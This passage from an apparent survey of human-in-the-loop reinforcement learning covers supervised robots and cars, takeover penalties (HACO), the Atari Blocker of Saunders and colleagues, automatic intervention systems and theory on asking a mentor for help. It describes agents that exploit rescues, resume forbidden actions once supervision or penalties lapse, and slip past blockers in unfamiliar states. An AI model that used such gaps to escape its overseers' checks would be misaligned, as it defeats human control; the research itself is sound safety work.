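ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of algorithms, and identical rankings give ρ = 1. Only the progress-based supervisor matched the human ranking exactly. With six algorithms, swapping two adjacent ranks would have reduced ρ to 0.94.

Six algorithms is a small sample. A random order would match the human ranking only once in 720 tries, so the match is probably not luck. But three of the algorithms are closely related, because Q-OIL with a bonus of zero is the same as the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed, so their order may mean little. The human ranking is also based on only one run per person for each algorithm and task, and four other people might have produced a slightly different order.

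The test also covered only two short tasks with a robot arm, and the researchers had fitted the progress-based supervisor to people doing similar tasks. That supervisor may not predict how people would supervise a car or a humanoid robot, where one dangerous action can be enough reason to step in. Until someone tests this, researchers would do well to try several kinds of simulated supervisor and then repeat the most important comparisons with people.

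## Withdrawing the human: dependence and automatic replacements

A robot that succeeds in every supervised attempt may still fail once its supervisor leaves. Sometimes training can't prevent this. For example, an agent that uses a physician's choices as clues to facts it can't observe will still need the physician. More often, the dependence comes from what the agent learned while the supervisor was there. The agent may never have seen what follows its own mistakes, its value estimates may include the effect of being rescued, or a penalty that ends with the supervision may have been restraining its behaviour.

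### Mistakes that someone always puts right

A supervisor who corrects every slip immediately leaves the replay buffer without examples of the robot recovering, or failing to recover, by itself. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the robot has a 2% chance of slipping at each one. With the supervisor, it always succeeds. Alone, a robot that can't recover succeeds only if it never slips, which happens 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. If it could recover from four slips in five, it would succeed 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 82% of the time with the same chance of slipping.

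Unsupervised attempts then go well until the first error and fail afterwards. Researchers can confirm the cause by checking the replay buffer for the states that follow such errors. If the human is in control in nearly all of them, the robot has had almost no practice acting in those states.

To keep the robot from depending on help, the supervisor can let harmless failures continue so that the robot practices recovering from them. If the robot drops a sponge, the supervisor can wait to see whether it picks the sponge up, and take over only when it is handling something breakable, such as glass. Short corrections also help because they leave more of the recovery to the robot. The supervisor can also correct fewer mistakes over time, starting with nine in ten, then half, then very few. PHIL's preview makes early corrections possible, which prevent errors but also deprive the robot of practice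 in recovering from them. Early corrections therefore probably suit robots that will rarely make mistakes after training.

### Charging the agent for a rescue

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) explain in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* how a car can learn to seek its supervisor's help. In their method, HACO, a person with a steering wheel and pedals watches a simulated car and takes over when it gets into danger. The car receives no reward from the simulator. As in Proxy Value Propagation, its critic assigns a higher value to the human's action than to the one it replaced, and passes these values back to earlier steps.

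The values therefore describe what happens when the car and the human drive together. If the human always steers back from the edge of the road, heading for the edge leads to highly valued actions, so the car learns to do it. The warning sign during training is takeovers that don't become rarer and keep happening in the same kind of place.

The remedy is to charge the agent for triggering help, and the charge has to outweigh the benefit of the rescue. In the memory card example, the critic valued tilting the card at 0.54 because the operator would finish the job, and the more careful movement at 0.32. A charge of more than 0.22 would reverse that order. HACO makes the charge depend on how much the car's action differs from the human's:

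charge = 1 − cos(angle between the two actions)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. If the car is accelerating straight ahead and the human brakes, the penalty is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the car was already braking as hard as the human but also steering slightly, the penalty is about 0.04. Only the direction of the action vector counts, so a car that brakes far too gently receives no penalty. HACO applies the penalty at the first step of a takeover. A second critic estimates future penalties, and HACO trains the policy to maximise value minus that estimate.

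Li and colleagues trained the car for about 50 minutes, or 30,000 steps, and the human controlled 28% of those steps. They then tested it without the human in scenes it had not seen.

| Version | Success without the human |
|---|---|
| HACO | 83% |
| Longer, less frequent takeovers | 40% |
| A fixed charge of 1 for each takeover | 0% |
| No charge | 0% |

Without a penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. With a fixed penalty, it never left its starting point, much like the spacecraft that learned to hover. Li and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers, which can penalize the car for an action that was already getting it out of trouble. HACO's rule penalizes such an action only slightly because it resembles what the human does next. The researchers ran each altered version only once, but a drop from 83% to 0% is unlikely to be due to chance.

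An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with penalties for collisions reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,800 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO. HACO also picked up the human's habits. People usually slow down to rescue a car, so HACO's cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

A car can learn to drive alone without a separate penalty for interventions. The version of Proxy Value Propagation by Peng and colleagues has no such penalty, but it also trains the policy to copy the human. In simulated driving with a program as the supervisor, it completed more drives than HACO and needed less help. The researchers tested the cars without the supervisor after every 200 steps of training, so the completed drives don't include rescues.

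### Lessons that leave with the supervisor

An agent may also have learned the right behaviour, but only because a penalty makes it pay. In the corridor example, a robot that loses 20 points for each blocked attempt to cross the doorway learns this value, where g is the share of attempts that the supervisor blocks:

value of "cross" = 10 × (1 − g) − 20 × g = 10 − 30g

With g = 0.9, the value is −17, so the robot turns back. Suppose the supervisor leaves and training continues. Each exploratory crossing now earns 10 points and no penalty. With a learning rate of 0.2, five of these crossings raise the value from −17 to about 1. That is more than turning back is worth, so the robot starts to cross by choice.

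Tapering supervision doesn't solve this problem, but it lets the supervisor see it. The value of an attempt becomes positive once the supervisor blocks fewer than a third of them, so the agent starts crossing again while the supervisor is still there. To prevent the crossings from returning, the designer can stop the agent's learning when the supervisor leaves, include the harm in the permanent reward, or leave a program in place that keeps blocking and penalising attempts.

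The three causes of dependence can look the same while the supervisor is present. Testing the agent alone, first with learning switched off and then with it on, should help tell them apart.

| Cause | Alone, learning off | Alone, learning on |
|---|---|---|
| It never saw its own mistakes | Fails after its first error | May learn to recover, if failures do no lasting harm |
| Its values count on rescue | Heads for places where help used to come | May lose the habit, since no rescue follows |
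| The penalty has gone | Behaves as it did in training | Gets worse |

### A program that copies the supervisor's blocks

Saunders and colleagues tested replacing the supervisor with a program. They treated one outcome in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A supervisor could prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

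For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to copy these decisions. A missed catastrophe was worse than a needless block, so the researchers set the Blocker to intervene even when it was fairly unsure. The Blocker took over from the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

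Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker in charge, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. Some still occurred because the agent reached situations that the Blocker misjudged. An earlier version of the Blocker had allowed one death per 500 frames. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in its 20,000 training frames, retraining it cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

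The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it with other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. One period of human work can therefore protect several agents, at least when the catastrophe is as easy to recognise as a position on the screen.

### Why the agent kept trying

The agents themselves had not become safe. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were free to carry out catastrophic actions once the human had left. Catastrophes became rare in all three games but showed no sign of ending, even in Pong and Road Runner, where the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode.

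In Pong, the agent with a Blocker also kept attempting forbidden moves, about once in 100 episodes. It drew its actions at random from its policy, so it might have drawn a bad one now and then. It might also have forgotten what it had learned. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, its recent experience no longer contains any, and updates meant for other situations can gradually change what it does near the danger. To find out which explanation was right, the researchers switched off the randomness, the learning, or both.

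| How the agent chose actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

The attempts became more frequent when the agent always took the most probable action, and they fell only when learning stopped. If chance had been the main cause, always taking the most probable action should have reduced them. The probability that the agent's policy gave to a catastrophic action also kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3 after the agent had mastered the game. This is good evidence of forgetting, though it comes from one game and one learning algorithm.

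The agent must therefore keep receiving the penalty to retain what it learned from it, so it depends on the Blocker as it once depended on the human. Anyone who wants to remove the Blocker should first stop the agent from learning and from choosing actions at random.

### What the blocks cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human work needed to train a Blocker with a simple formula:

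human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds of human time, or about 4.4 hours.

Examples of catastrophes were easy to collect because a new agent attempts them often. After 200,000 frames, the agent had mostly learned to avoid them and attempted one only about once every 100,000 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting the same 120 examples from an agent like that would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. So the safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to train a Blocker for it.

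Hazards that are hard to reach also increase the time a human must spend watching. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, someone would have to watch for two and a half years. Saunders and colleagues suggest making catastrophes more common in the data by using agents that seek out danger early on. The human could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar places, but then the program that calls the human back must never miss a new danger.

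Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, got more from each human decision by changing which agent the human watched. Their agent first learned to predict the results of its actions, then used those predictions to plan. On a small simulated island, where entering the water was the catastrophe, they trained one Blocker on 1,000 steps from this planning agent and another on 1,000 steps from an ordinary agent. In a test, the first Blocker caught every dangerous action and made the right decision 89% of the time, compared with 96% and 78% for the second.

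During training, the full system still entered the water 22 times, compared with 157 times for an ordinary agent with a Blocker and 188 times for an ordinary agent without one. A Blocker that misses nothing in a test can therefore miss dangers in use, presumably because the agent later reaches states unlike those in the test.

### Helpers that learn when to step in

A Blocker can stop a bad action, but it can't get a stuck robot moving again. Two systems from 2026 do both the noticing and the recovering. *UniIntervene* steps in when progress stalls. A network trained beforehand on successful and failed attempts scores the robot's progress from 0 to 1, and the system calculates:

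risk = (1 − score now) × sum over recent steps of (expected gain − actual gain)

Older steps count for less in the risk calculation. Suppose the score should rise by 0.02 per step but has been stuck at 0.2 for ten steps. Without the discount for older steps, the risk is (1 − 0.2) × 10 × 0.02 = 0.16. The same stall at a score of 0.9 gives a risk of only 0.02. Robots often make no progress for a moment while they adjust their grip, so the system intervenes only when a stall lasts long enough to push the risk over a limit.

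To recover, the system searches a memory of earlier interventions for the situation most like the present one. Each entry includes a better state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. A second policy steers the robot towards the state in the matching entry, and then the ordinary policy resumes. In tests on two tasks, removing this memory lowered average success from 95% to 85%.

With UniIntervene, human operators controlled 14.6% of the training steps on five tasks with a real robot arm, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL alone. The operators still had to deal with rare, unsafe and unfamiliar failures. The 14.6% does not include any human work that went into the stored interventions.

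UniIntervene's alarm stays fixed while the robot improves, so the help it triggers can fail to match what the robot needs. *UniIntervene++* replaces the fixed alarm with a scheduler that learns during training which of three controllers, the robot's own policy or one of two helpers, is likely to earn the most reward. One helper steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration. The other follows a program for the task, built from steps such as moving, gripping and holding, so it can reopen an empty gripper and try again. The scheduler chooses again whenever a controller finishes its turn.

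Automatic helpers can make a robot dependent, just as a human can. The scheduler might also keep choosing a reliable helper and never detect that the robot has improved. *UniIntervene++* therefore sets aside periods when the robot must act without its helpers. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path and stays close to it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, while straying too far shortens it.

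People controlled 0.77% of the training steps on average, compared with 54.0% for HIL-SERL and 18.8% for UniIntervene on the same five tasks. Most of these takeovers came early in training, when the untrained policy got into unsafe states. The robot still received help on 56% of all steps, but nearly all of it was automatic. On the ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

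Removing the task program reduced success to 0% on both tasks where this was tested. The 0.77% doesn't include the work of preparing such a program, so some of the human effort may have moved from operating the controls to preparation. It is also unclear how much the unassisted periods contributed, because every version with a scheduler included them.

### The theory of asking a human to act

All these systems allow the agent some mistakes. If a single mistake can be irreversible, no learning method can rely on trial and error alone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns 1 at every step, and action *b* leads into a trap that earns 0 forever. In the other, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't guarantee a good result in both.

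In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that explore enough to be certain of approaching the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Their alternative, Mentee, leaves the exploring to a mentor, and how often it does so depends on how much it expects to learn. Mentee is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance.

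Kosoy's agent can hand any step to an adviser, who then acts in its place. The adviser must be "sane", which means never taking an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, having at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser, one of which is true, and drops hypotheses as the evidence makes them improbable. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action in the same state under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates.

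Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero as it plans further ahead. Delegation also becomes rare, since the limit on the number of delegations grows only tenfold when the planning horizon grows 10,000-fold. The agent can eventually outperform its adviser, who needs to find the best action only occasionally.

The supervisor in the corridor example would not count as sane. At the doorway, crossing is the best action under the reward, but the supervisor never chooses it. Kosoy's guarantee therefore doesn't cover an adviser who protects something the reward leaves out.

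*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the requirement of a finite list of world models. Its agent can consider infinitely many, including models in which the next event depends on everything that has happened so far. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, then follows the policy whose worst-case result across those models is best.

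Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5 under every model. An untried action is worth 0.9 under a model with probability 0.70, and 0.1 under one with probability 0.26. With β = 0.95, the agent must consider both models. The worst case for the untried action is then 0.1, so the agent chooses the familiar one. With β = 0.6, it considers only the more probable model and tries the new action.

A very pessimistic agent hardly explores, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate for itself by more than a random margin, the mentor acts.

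Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't need to specify the event, but it has to belong to a class that the agent's models can represent. The method requires a calculation that is intractable in general.

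### How quickly requests become rare

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a simpler test, which is whether the present situation resembles one the agent has already asked about. In their model, every step carries some risk of catastrophe that the agent can't observe. It can only ask a mentor, who always gives the same answer in the same situation. Their main assumption limits the harm of using an answer from a different situation:

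added risk ≤ L × distance between the two situations

Here L is a constant. This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose an agent faces a million steps spread over 10,000 kinds of situation, and knowing the right action in one kind doesn't help it find the right action in another. If the agent has asked about only a few kinds, it has to guess in the rest, and with two possible actions it guesses wrong half the time. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025%, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is about four in a million. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of requests falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

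The result is much better if the mentor follows a rule simple enough that an agent could learn it from examples if mistakes were harmless. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and takes the predicted action if the mentor has chosen it in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor, and it also occasionally asks at random. As the planned number of steps grows, the total risk the agent adds to the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

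The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn high rewards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can, even with infinitely many states and no chance to start again. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and its rate of requests still falls to zero. Leaving out constants, the limit on the share of steps with a request is:

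share = T^(−1/(2n + 2))

T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, the limit on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help is about 3% over a million steps. With ten, it is 53%, and it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to bring it down to 1%. An agent may ask much less often than this worst-case limit. But for a robot that learns from camera images, the proof that requests eventually become rare is little help in predicting how soon the human can leave.

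### When the adviser errs or the world changes

| Type of agent | If the adviser errs | If the world changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates to a sane adviser | It may treat a fatal action as safe if the adviser might take it | The change has to be part of a hypothesis on its list |
| Pessimistic, with a mentor | It loses its protection against an event once the mentor has caused it | One of its models has to describe how the world changes |
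| Asks in unfamiliar situations | It is about as safe as the mentor, fatal errors included | Risks may vary, but the mentor's rule has to stay the same |

A mentor's small errors can add up over a long run. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding one over 10,000 steps, so an agent that is almost as safe as this mentor is not safe. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists it may be better to avoid the use. Real supervisors are also less consistent than the theory requires, as the repeated viewings in the *GAINS* study showed.

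A change in the world is dangerous when the agent can't detect it. Suppose the doorway in the corridor example is now dry and someone has varnished the long route instead. If the robot's description of its situation doesn't include the state of the floor, the long route still looks familiar, so the robot takes it without asking. The random requests in Plaut and colleagues' method could eventually reveal the supervisor's new answer, but they too become rarer the longer the agent is meant to run.
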